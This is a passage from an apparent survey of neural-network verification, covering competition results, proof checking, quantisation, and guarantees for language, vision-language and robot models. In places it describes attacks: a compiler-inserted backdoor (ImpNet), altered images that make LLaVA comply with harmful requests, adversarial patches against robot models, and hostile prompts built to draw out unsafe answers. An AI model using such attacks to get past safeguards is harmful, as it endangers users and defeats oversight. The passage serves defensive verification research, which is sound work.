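| CORA | 0 | 18 | 36 | 0 |

The designers had stated that every property was false, yet the official results counted the 30 "unsat" answers as correct. The rules relied on the counterexamples that tools submitted, and for those instances the counterexamples apparently failed the exact check. Kaulen and colleagues say they will explore using known answers to judge such benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues say the same a year later.

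α,β-CROWN's perfect result is weaker evidence than it looks, because its own team proposed the benchmark. Any team that knows all the properties are false can also set its tool never to answer "unsat" there, which would hide a bug without fixing it. SAT ReLU is harder to game in this way because half of its properties are true.

In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers for NeuralSAT, up from 5 in 2025, and one for α,β-CROWN, up from none. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, but the regular track had grown from 16 benchmarks to 24 and the rule for counterexamples had changed. The number of recorded errors therefore depends heavily on the test.

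The organisers counted 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, the most for any tool. This doesn't mean that Agate gave 955 false proofs. Shriver reports that a late bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid. This kind of bug is easy to notice because the counterexamples fail as soon as anyone runs them, but a bug that produces false proofs can go unnoticed for years.

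Developers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It decided 3,108 of the 3,373 regular instances, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. The competition listed none of its answers as wrong, but it can only catch an error when another tool's counterexample reveals it.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

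Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that proving such a program correct is usually intractable. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof for a much simpler program, called a proof checker, to check. A user then has to trust only the checker, no matter who or what wrote the verifier.

In the small network from the earlier examples, inputs range from −1 to 1 and the property to prove is f < 2.5, so a counterexample would need f ≥ 2.5. The verifier splits on both neurons. For each case, the proof records which input limits to add up and how many times to count each one.

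| Active neurons | f equals | Limits to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2·x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | f ≤ 2 |
| First only | x1 + x2 | (x1 ≤ 1) + (x2 ≤ 1) | f ≤ 2 |
| Second only | x1 − x2 | (x1 ≤ 1) + (−x2 ≤ 1) | f ≤ 2 |
| Neither | 0 | None | f = 0 |

Every result contradicts f ≥ 2.5. The checker confirms that the four cases cover all possibilities and repeats the additions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, so every closed case in a correct search has a certificate of this kind.

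*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou. The checker walks through the tree of splits and recomputes the combination at each leaf. It never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If rounding error led Marabou to a wrong "unsat", the check fails at some leaf and the user gets a warning.

These proofs can be very large because they may need a separate entry for every leaf, whereas a counterexample is a single list of numbers. Reluplex's longest successful run on ACAS Xu made 548,496 splits, which would give a tree with about as many leaves. If each leaf needed 600 multipliers of eight bytes, the proof would take up 2.6 gigabytes, for a network of only 300 ReLUs. The 2022 paper also explains why no one should expect a general way to keep proofs short. Finding one would prove that NP equals coNP, which is a major open problem in computer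 science and may well be false.

The proofs a verifier produces can often be shortened, because its search derives many facts, such as tighter limits on a neuron, that the final argument doesn't use. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that remove these facts and then other unnecessary dependencies. The best method made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but added 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time.

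The checker can have faults too. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors like the verifier's, though to a smaller degree. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This checker uses exact arithmetic, which is slower, so it offers several modes that trade reliability against speed. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) proves properties of the checker itself, including the mathematics behind it, such as its use of the Farkas lemma.

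The competition does not yet require proofs of "unsat" answers. Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a long-term goal. They cite recent work by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, from the group behind NeuralSAT, and by Yizhak Elboher and colleagues, who include developers of Marabou and CORA. A requirement would help most with answers like NNV's on CIFAR-100, which rest on a conformal guarantee and so come without such a proof.

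### From the verified file to the running program

Even a checked proof covers only the network in the file that the verifier read. In the competition this is an ONNX file, a standard description of a network's layers and weights. Before a company deploys a network, a compiler usually translates the file into instructions for a particular chip, and may merge layers or reorder additions. Childress and colleagues identify the difference between a compiled network and its source definition as a particular difficulty for formal verification.

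Developers also often quantise a network, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster and uses less memory. Suppose that one class leads another by

0.304·x1 − 0.296·x2,

where both inputs lie between 0.99 and 1. The lead is never less than 0.00496, so a verifier can prove that the answer never changes. Rounding both weights to 0.30 makes the minimum −0.003. The proof was correct, but the program that runs does not have the property.

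A proof with a large enough margin still holds after the network is quantised. If quantisation changes each class score by at most δ, the top class's lead over any other class changes by at most 2δ. With δ = 0.01, a proof that the lead is at least 0.05 would still guarantee a lead of at least 0.03. But the bound δ has to hold for every input in the allowed set, and running the original and quantised networks on test images only gives an estimate of it.

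Finding a guaranteed δ is another verification problem, with two networks and one shared input. The first version of VNN-LIB could not describe problems with several networks, but version 2.0 can. PyRAT's developers say their tool supported such properties in 2026.

Another option is to verify the quantised network directly. The competition's traffic sign benchmark uses extremely quantised networks, in which nearly all the weights are +1 or −1. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN had results on it. It found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 instances and proved none, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well verifiers can prove true properties of quantised networks.

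An attacker can also exploit the translation step. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack in which a compromised compiler adds a hidden branch that reacts only to a very specific input pattern. A sound proof about the ONNX file would cover the effects of a branch hidden in that file on all the allowed inputs, but it doesn't cover a branch that the compiler adds later. The added branch leaves the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged, and according to Childress and colleagues, nobody can detect the trigger without reverse-engineering the compiled machine code.

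## Language models: what has been proved, 2019 to 2026

A verifier works on lists of numbers, but language model users type words, and most lists of numbers that a language model could process correspond to no sentence. This hardly matters for images, because pixels are already numbers and any list of colour values is a picture of some kind.

### Why text is harder than pixels

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a sound verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every input in the set it is checking.

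The set of images around a single photograph is very large, but a verifier can enclose it in a box because one step in a pixel value barely changes the picture. Tokens have no such scale, so token 5,001 in the vocabulary is not a slightly altered version of token 5,000. Changing one letter can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as with "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe." Anyone who writes a property for text therefore has to decide which changes should leave the model's answer the same.

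Even a short list of permitted word changes produces a huge set of sentences. If each word in a ten-word sentence has eight permitted choices, including the original, there are 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, possible sentences. A computer that checks 1,000 sentences a second would need about 12 days to check them all, and about 37 million years if the sentence had 20 words.

A language model's output is also harder to verify than an image classifier's. An image classifier answers in one pass, while a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A 32-token answer therefore takes 32 passes, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^160 possible answers of that length. A condition such as "the answer contains no private email address" applies to the complete answer, so bounds on the first token's scores do very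 little to establish whether it holds.

### Word substitution in 2019

Early proofs about text dealt only with classifiers, such as those that label a film review positive or negative. A survey by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, lists two from 2019 on word substitution, by Jia and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. Both tried to prove that no combination of permitted word swaps could change the classifier's answer. Huang and colleagues also allowed changes to single characters.

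Both teams used GloVe, a fixed table that gives each word one vector regardless of context. The verifier can therefore find the smallest box that contains the vectors of the permitted words at each position in the sentence. It then passes all the boxes through the network with interval bounds, which covers all 1.07 billion sentences in one calculation.

The boxes also contain points that belong to no word. Suppose that a vector has only two numbers, and that three words are interchangeable:

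| Word | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| great | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

A classifier that adds the two numbers gives every word a score of 1.1. But the box runs from 0.5 to 0.9 in one direction and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the other, so the interval bounds on the score are 0.7 and 1.5. Over ten such words, the true total is always 11, while the bounds are 7 and 15, so the verifier cannot prove that the total exceeds 10, even though it does. Both teams compensated by also using interval bounds in training, as developers of image classifiers do.

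Their networks had roughly 100,000 parameters. Other groups covered word deletion and other kinds of network, but no method in the survey that gives a definite proof was applied to a network with more than about a million parameters. Two transformer verifiers, CROWN's extension to attention (2020) and DeepT (2021), handled the largest of these networks. By 2023, randomised smoothing had been applied to a transformer with about a billion parameters. The smoothing methods in the survey used between 5,000 and about 30,000 samples.

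The list of permitted swaps can be wrong. In one data set that Jia and colleagues used, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Casadio and colleagues note that replacing "good" with "best" can change the correct answer. A proof that the classifier's answer stays the same would then prove that it makes a mistake. Only some of the earlier papers tried to allow for this.

### safeNLP

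Casadio and several of the same colleagues also proposed safeNLP, the only language benchmark in the 2025 competition. Most earlier work had used film reviews, where a mistake does little harm. safeNLP uses two sets of questions that people might ask a chatbot. One has 6,800 queries, many of them ways of asking "Are you a robot?", which some laws would require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other has 2,917 medical and non-medical questions, so that a system can recognise when a user is asking for medical advice.

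The designers built each verification problem from a sentence in the class to be recognised. They generated variants meant to keep the sentence's meaning, changing letters and words by rule and having a language model called Vicuna rephrase whole sentences. Sentence-BERT turned each variant into an embedding, and the smallest 30-dimensional box containing these embeddings became the set X. The property to verify is that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class. Kaulen and colleagues report a time limit of 20 seconds per problem.

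α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 problems. It proved 433 and found counterexamples for the other 647, or 60 per cent. The designers had trained both classifiers against attacks inside boxes of this kind, so the high rate of failure is not a result of ignoring the property in training.

The proof covers only the classifier, not Sentence-BERT. When a user types a new question, such as "Is there a person at the other end?", Sentence-BERT converts it into 30 numbers. The classifier is guaranteed to recognise the question if those numbers fall inside a verified box, but not otherwise. The developer can find out whether they do only by running Sentence-BERT on the question, and running the small classifier as well takes almost no extra work and gives its answer directly. The proof also doesn't cover how the chatbot acts on the classifier's label.

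A refutation is limited in the same way, because the counterexample is a point in the box that may not be the embedding of any sentence. The 647 refutations therefore do not show that 647 of these questions have a rewording that the classifier would misclassify.

### Boxes of numbers and sets of sentences

Usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

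This problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. If the embeddings of a sentence's variants filled a round ball that just touched every side of its box, the ball would take up 79 per cent of the box in two dimensions, but only about two parts in 100 trillion in 30 dimensions. The classifier would have to be right in all the remaining space too, and a counterexample there could prevent a proof even though no variant comes near it.

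The ideal shape is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points, but it takes too much computation in this many dimensions. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the box to align with the points. In two dimensions, an upright box around a thin strip of points along the diagonal of a square covers the whole square. If the strip is a tenth as wide as the square, a rotated box covers only about 14 per cent of that area.

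Shrinking the region also makes proofs easier, but it leaves fewer sentences inside. In the extreme case, a developer could prove every property for a tiny ball around each known sentence, but no new sentence would fall inside any of the balls. To measure this, Casadio and colleagues generate further variants of a sentence and count how many fall inside the verified region. They report that boxes built from rephrased sentences were easier to verify than plain balls and contained more of the variants, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape.

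The region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. For example, Vicuna's rephrasings of the test question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" include "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If that sentence's embedding lies inside the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly label it as asking whether the chatbot is human.

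### Calculating the probability of an answer

Verifiers of generated text start from a fixed prompt, so they do not need to describe a set of sentences. They also do not analyze the network's layers. For any text, the model returns an exact probability for each possible next token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and of stopping after the last one. If the first token has a probability of 0.7 and the model then stops with a probability of 0.9, that one-token answer has a probability of 0.63. Adding up the probabilities of all the bad answers would give the exact probability of a bad answer.

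A language model has far too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities, but a few tokens usually hold most of the probability at each step. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, measured this on 153 prompts. For Google's Gemma models, the three most likely tokens had an average combined probability of over 90 per cent at each step. Llama 2's probability was spread across more tokens.

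LLMChecker builds a tree of possible answers. At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a limit. It assigns the rest to a terminal state, where the branch ends. A separate program scores each text in the tree, for example by counting male and female terms. A model checker, an established type of program, then calculates the probability of reaching a given kind of state in the tree.

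They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. These are some of their results:

| Opening words | Model | Event | New tokens | Texts in the tree | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Gemma-7B | Close match to the novel | 5 | 1,823 | 33% |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Gemma-2B | Close match to the novel | 5 | 1,843 | 6% |
| "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | Leans towards male terms | 5 | 255,085 | 3.65% |
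| "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | Leans towards female terms | 5 | 260,351 | 0.30% |
| "The exam was" | Gemma-7B | Clearly positive tone | 4 | 185 | 10% |

The first Mistral query took more than 13 hours for an answer of five tokens. In the longest test, the models wrote ten.

These probabilities are exact for the pruned tree but only lower bounds for the actual model, because some of the discarded answers may also count towards the event. A result of zero would therefore not rule the event out. The threshold for the two Mistral rows was 80 per cent per step, so after five steps the tree may contain as little as 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, of the total probability, and possibly less where the limit of 15 tokens applies.

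When Gemma-2B generated two new tokens with up to 32,000 choices per step, the probability of male terms was 0.5 per cent. Cutting the choices to nine per step reduced the tree from 9,637 texts to 499 and the probability to 0.4 per cent. Replacing "player" in the prompt with "athlete" or "champ" made male terms much more likely than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock", so a result for one prompt is weak evidence about a similar one.

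### BEAVER

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tracks the discarded probability, which gives an upper limit as well as a lower one. The verifier needs a prompt, the model's token probabilities and a fixed program that judges whether a complete answer is acceptable. It always extends the most likely text it has not yet settled.

Suppose that a prompt asks for someone's email address. To keep the example short, treat both "Sorry" and the address as single tokens.

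| Step | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass gives "Sorry" 0.7, the address 0.2, all other tokens 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The answer ends after "Sorry" with probability 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 |
| The answer ends after the address with probability 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

After three passes, the probability of an acceptable answer must lie between 0.63 and 0.84. The lower limit is the total probability of the answers that the judging program has accepted, and the upper limit adds the probability of everything still undecided. Both limits are sound after every step, so a user can stop after any of them.

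A complete search of the 10^160 possible answers would never finish, so BEAVER stops when every unfinished text has a probability below a tolerance, such as 0.001. The probabilities of all texts of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can exceed 0.001. For answers of up to 32 tokens, the search needs fewer than 32,000 passes. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order reaches a given tolerance in fewer passes, because any verifier has to extend every unfinished text above the tolerance and BEAVER extends only those.

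The tests covered five publicly downloadable models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the results for 300 prompts on each of two tasks, with answers of at most 32 tokens. A prompt is "risky" if more than 10 per cent of its answers are unacceptable, "safe" if at least 90 per cent are acceptable, and "open" if the limits were too far apart to decide.

| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: open | Toxic text: risky | Toxic text: safe | Toxic text: open |
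|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The counts of risky prompts are high because each prompt combined a request from an existing safety benchmark with instructions written to draw out bad behaviour. The judging programs also differ in reliability. In a third task, on privacy, an answer fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from Enron's leaked correspondence, which is easy to check. An answer counts as toxic if the classifier Detoxify gives it, or its opening part, a score of at least 0.5, so any mistakes Detoxify makes carry over into the limits.

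The search can also label a prompt "safe" when up to 10 per cent of the answers to it would be toxic. BEAVER has difficulty ruling out rare failures because it starts with the most likely answers and may never reach the others. On the toxicity task, its average lower and upper limits for Qwen2.5-14B were 0.4 and 39.4 per cent, although every search had reached its tolerance. The undecided 39 per cent consists of a great many unlikely continuations, any of which could be harmless or harmful.

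### How BEAVER compares with sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws complete answers at random and adds up their exact probabilities. On the toxicity task, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the passes. On the insecure code task, it identified 1.2 times as many with two thirds of the passes. The random method uses up to 32 passes on each answer, and drawing the same answer twice adds no information.

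This comparison favours BEAVER because both methods had to reach certainty. A tester who accepts 95 per cent confidence can sample answers, count the failures and bound the failure rate with the Clopper–Pearson method. Ten answers take at most 320 passes, and if four of them are toxic, the true rate is above 15 per cent at that confidence. BEAVER used between about 450 and 600 passes per prompt on four of the five models, so counting failures is likely to be quicker when many answers are bad. But BEAVER's result for each prompt contains no sampling error, so anyone with the same weights can recompute it.

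It can also prove that a prompt is safe, in the limited sense it uses. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, Nazeri and colleagues' method, which adds up the probabilities of harmful answers, cannot do this because it gives only a lower bound on the risk.

To extend their exact results to many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled prompts at random and calculated a statistical bound. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the hostile prompts in their privacy test are risky for every model. For insecure code, the figure is at least 27 per cent for every model.

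The researchers also tested two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. A developer might read the chain to judge whether the answer will be safe. For each of ten prompts per task, they sampled 50 chains and ran BEAVER on the answers that could follow. When the chain contained a secure draft of the code, the answer was risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other. When the chain contained a decision to refuse a toxic request, the answer was risky in 5.8 and 3.0 per cent of cases.

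Length is the main obstacle to using BEAVER more widely. If the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, even the most likely text has a probability below 0.001 after 66 tokens, so the search would stop before the end of any longer answer. Ordinary chatbot replies can run to several hundred tokens. The calculated limits also apply only when the model picks tokens from its unaltered probabilities, at a temperature of 1. A company using another setting would need a new calculation.

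### Replacing the transformer with an automaton

Proving a result for many texts at once requires a simpler description of the model. Agarwal and colleagues propose a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. Each token moves the machine between states and multiplies a running number by a weight. The value of a text is the sum of the final numbers from all routes the machine could take. Algorithms already exist for checking properties of such machines and for deciding whether two are equivalent.

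The method applies to a one-layer transformer with a single attention head, no further network after the attention step, and one number as its output. The first stage rewrites attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time. This works because attention computes a weighted average, which a program can update without storing all the earlier values. For example, if the first token has a value of 10 and the next has a value of 11, each with a weight of 1, the total weight becomes 2 and the average becomes 10.5.

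The published formulas mistakenly divide the finished average by the total weight a second time, which would give 5.25 in this example. Omitting this last division fixes the construction.

The second stage builds a large table. Each row stands for the beginning of a text and each column for an ending, and each entry is the network's output for the two joined together. The table shows how many states an automaton needs. If the output halves with every token, each row is a multiple of the first, and one state is enough. In general, if every row is a combination of r basic rows, an automaton with r states reproduces the network exactly on texts up to the chosen length. Agarwal and colleagues also bound the error when this is only approximately true. Longer texts add a further error that depends on how likely they are.

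The table grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens each, it has about 10^20 entries. A computer that ran the network a billion times a second would need more than 3,000 years to fill it in.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a given automaton. The test needs only samples, so it could in principle apply to a model whose weights are secret. But the number of samples grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts, reaching hundreds of millions for 10^10 texts. They acknowledge that they have not tried the method on a real transformer because of the number of samples required.

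### Model sizes and what remains unproved

The table compares these results with one of the large open-weight models of 2026. For word substitution and text transformers, it gives only orders of magnitude, taken from the survey by Casadio and colleagues.

| Work | Largest model, in parameters | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, 2025 | 4,226 | Every point in a box of embeddings |
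| Word substitution, 2019 | About 100,000 | Every permitted rewording of one sentence |
| Text transformers, 2020 and 2021 | About 1 million | Every point near one sentence's embeddings |
| LLMChecker, 2025 | 7 billion | Likely answers to one prompt, up to 10 tokens |
| BEAVER, 2025 | 70 billion | Share of acceptable answers to one prompt, up to 32 tokens |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, for comparison | 1.6 trillion | – |

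V4 Pro is about 380 million times the size of a safeNLP classifier and 23 times the size of the largest model in the BEAVER tests. The table omits the weighted automata because nobody has built one from a real model.

Verification moved from models with a million parameters to models with billions by taking on an easier problem. The verifiers in the first three rows prove something about every input in a set and have to bound each operation inside the network. LLMChecker and BEAVER examine one prompt at a time and only have to run the model. The number of passes BEAVER needs does not grow with the size of the model. On the toxicity task, it needed an average of 511 passes for Llama-3.3-70B and 595 for Gemma-3-12B, which is about a sixth of the size. Someone with enough hardware could probably run BEAVER on V4 Pro, but outsiders could not run it on a model whose owner keeps the token probabilities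 secret.

None of this work proves that a deployed language model answers every prompt acceptably, treats all rewordings of a question alike, or will never give a harmful answer to even one particular prompt. The most conclusive results about widely available models are proofs of failure. For 279 of the 300 hostile prompts, for example, Detoxify rates more than 10 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's answers as toxic.

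## Models that combine images, text and action

A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, such as a photograph and a question about it. Verifying one combines difficulties that arise separately in other networks. A verifier must account for pixel values that can change by tiny amounts, text that changes only in whole tokens, and attention layers that mix the two. If the model controls a robot, each output also affects the next camera image.

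### Two encoders and a shared space

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, describe how it works. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, and training adjusts both encoders so that an image and its caption have a high dot product. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a picture of a ship". The score of class j is

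score_j = v · t_j,

where v is the image's embedding and t_j is the prompt's. The answer is the class with the highest score.

If the prompts are fixed, each t_j is a constant and this last step is linear, so a verifier only has to bound the image encoder. If the prompts can vary too, it also has to bound the text encoder and then the product of two uncertain vectors, as it does for queries and keys in attention.

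Proving a property for each input separately does not prove it for both together. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The image is at (0.9, 0.44), "ship" at (1, 0) and "truck" at (0, 1), so "ship" scores 0.46 higher than "truck".

| Numbers that may move by up to 0.1 | Smallest lead of "ship" |
|---|---|
| The image's | 0.26 |
| The prompts' | 0.19 |
| Both | −0.008 |

A verifier could prove the first two cases, yet the answer can change when the image and the prompts vary together.

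A vision-language model that generates answers, such as LLaVA, passes the image and the prompt to a language model. A verifier would have to bound the attention between image patches and words and repeat this for every token of the answer.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's position, and outputs movements. OpenVLA, an open example, has 7 billion parameters. These models often output several steps at once, with a few numbers for each step. Some, such as π0, produce the numbers by refining random noise over several passes, and a verifier would have to bound every pass. Proving that the robot completes its task would also require guaranteed limits on how it moves and what its cameras then see.

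*RobustVLA* (2025) reports tests of models that combine images, text and action under 17 kinds of disturbance, affecting four kinds of input or output. Models hardened against visual changes did not hold up well against other kinds of disturbance. Because these results come from tests, they do not guarantee robustness.

### Certificates for CLIP

Nirala and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP with roughly 100 to 150 million parameters. The guarantee is probabilistic and covers changes to the image up to a given L2 distance, with the prompts fixed.

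Smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies took 67 seconds per ImageNet photograph. A new set of prompts would normally require running every copy through the model again, but the image embeddings do not depend on the prompts. Nirala and colleagues therefore stored the embeddings and computed only the new dot products, which gave the same certificate in 1.44 seconds. The stored embeddings take up hundreds of megabytes per image for each noise level. A faster version replaces them with a fitted multivariate normal distribution, but it produces estimates rather than certificates.

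A certificate for one wording does not apply to a similar one. The probability of the top class under noise could differ widely between two sets of prompts even when their cosine similarity was above 0.98 (1 means that two vectors point the same way).

The certified distance is also measured after preprocessing, which rescales the pixel values and may enlarge the image. Suppose preprocessing enlarges a 32 × 32 photograph to 224 × 224 pixels and divides each value by 0.27. Each original pixel becomes 49 pixels, which multiplies distances by about 7, and the division multiplies them by a further 3.7. A radius of 0.5 after preprocessing then corresponds to about 0.02 in the original photograph. Nirala and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's robustness in the original image space is quite limited.

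*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) describes a certificate for the image encoder, which other systems could reuse. The method smooths the embedding instead of the final answer and guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the attacked image. If the similarity is at least 0.9, for example, the attack turns the embedding by at most 26 degrees. The top class then cannot change if its prompt is more than 52 degrees closer to the original embedding than every other prompt. For a model that writes answers, a similar embedding does not guarantee a similar answer, because the language model still processes the embedding.

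### Certificates for written answers

Smoothing needs a small set of possible answers to count, but two written answers are rarely identical. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a second model to sort the answers into classes. They tested LLaVA 1.6 against an attack in which an altered image makes a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They kept the request fixed, added noise to the image and had Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, label each answer as harmful or harmless.

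Certificates of this kind usually need at least 10,000 samples, which is slow for a model that writes whole sentences. With 100 samples, the average certified radius was about half the radius with 10,000. As with image classifiers, the radius grows only slowly with the number of samples. At the noise level and 99.9 per cent confidence used in these experiments, 100 harmless answers out of 100 give a radius of about 0.75, and 10,000 out of 10,000 give about 1.6. On four A100 GPUs, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds.

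Seferis and colleagues also prove that the radius remains valid when the judging model makes mistakes, provided its error rate is below one half. Their proof assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. Without that assumption, the result can fail. Suppose 60 per cent of the answers are harmful, and the judge misses 40 per cent of those but never mislabels a harmless one. It then labels 64 per cent of all answers harmless, and the method certifies a model that usually complies with the request.

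The same method could apply to a robot with a fixed list of commands, such as "gripper-open" or "base-stop", because each command is already a class. Seferis and colleagues set out this case in theory but did not test it.

### Hiding a patch from a robot

Most robot models output continuous numbers, so two slightly different movements can both be right. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a defence against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places in the scene. The attacker may change every pixel in one region of limited size in each camera image, but cannot change the instruction.

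The defence relies on a set of masks that together hide every possible position of the patch. A mask 75 pixels wide, moved 38 pixels at a time, completely covers any patch up to 38 pixels wide in at least one position. For each decision, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Apply one mask and record the movement that the model chooses.
2. Keep that mask, add each of the others in turn and record the new movements.
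3. If all of them are close enough to the first movement, carry out the first movement. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must hide the patch completely, so the robot's movement is close to one the model would have chosen without seeing the patch. This is a proof, because it holds for any pattern on the patch and involves no sampling. It doesn't show that the movement is a good one, since the model may choose badly when two masks hide part of the scene. To guarantee that the robot completes its task, Lu and colleagues have to assume that every run succeeds if its movements stay this close to the masked ones. They support the assumption with tests.

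"Close enough" also depends on a tolerance, which Lu and colleagues used conformal prediction to set at about the median score of runs without an attack. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but allow larger deviations in each.

In simulated tasks with patches, an improved version of OpenVLA succeeded in 94 per cent of runs, all of them certified at every decision. π0 succeeded in 83.5 per cent, with 61.75 per cent certified. On a real robot using π0.5, a later model, the patch reduced the number of successful runs from nine out of ten to four. The defence raised it to six, of which three were certified.

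With 64 masks, the method needs at least 65 passes through the model to certify a decision, and can need up to 4,160 when certification fails. The certificate applies only to the run in progress, whereas a conventional verifier would establish before deployment which situations are safe.

### Verifying a small part of the robot

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) considers vision-language-action models that are far beyond what existing verifiers can handle. Its system, FEARL, therefore leaves the final decision to a small network. The large model processes the images and the instruction and sends the small network a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network combines this list with readings from safety sensors, such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the action. It has two layers of 32 units, which comes to about 2,000 parameters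 in the indoor navigation test.

The property might be that the robot never moves forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. It has to hold for every list that the large model could send, so a mistake or hallucination in that model cannot invalidate it. But the guarantee covers only obstacles that the sensors detect, so it excludes a low-lying obstacle that they miss, even if it appears in the camera image.

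The guarantee is also probabilistic, although sound verifiers can handle networks of this size. Corsi and colleagues used ε-ProVe, which maps the safe parts of the whole input space. Its result holds with a stated confidence and allows a small share of the certified region to be unsafe. Outside that region, a separate program checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

| Work | Model | What may vary | Guarantee |
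|---|---|---|---|
| Nirala and colleagues | CLIP and OpenCLIP, 100 to 150 million parameters | Image, within an L2 distance | Probabilistic |
| Seferis and colleagues | LLaVA 1.6, 7 to 34 billion depending on the version | Image, within an L2 distance | Probabilistic, and dependent on a judging model |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA, 7 billion, and three others | One region of each camera image | Proof about each certified movement, not about the task |
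| Corsi and colleagues | Safety network, about 2,000 | Sensor readings and the large model's message | Probabilistic |

No one appears to have published a sound proof that covers the whole network of a full-size multimodal model and every input in a set. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current guarantees largely do not cover how these models combine images and text, generate answers or follow instructions.

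### What the competition's benchmarks show

The VNN-COMP problems closest to multimodal systems involve only images and a few numbers. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the YOLO benchmark uses a reduced version of the YOLOv2 object detector, with images of 52 × 52 pixels. Each image has 8,112 colour values, one sixty-fourth as many as YOLOv2's usual 416 × 416 images. α,β-CROWN proved 61 of the benchmark's 72 properties.

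Each network in the cGAN benchmark joins an image generator to a distance estimator. The largest has 68 million parameters, about 900 times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition, yet three tools solved every instance. Each network has five inputs, one that sets the distance and four that vary the rest of the picture.

A verifier can split the ranges of five inputs, as with ACAS Xu, but splitting the ranges of the detector's 8,112 colour values is impractical. A larger network makes each part slower to bound but does not add inputs to split.

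The pixels of a generated picture also vary together. Suppose a generator takes one input x between 0 and 1 and produces two pixels, x and 1 − x, which a second network adds. The sum is always 1. A verifier that used only the range of each pixel would bound the sum between 0 and 2, but linear bounds through both networks cancel the x and give exactly 1.

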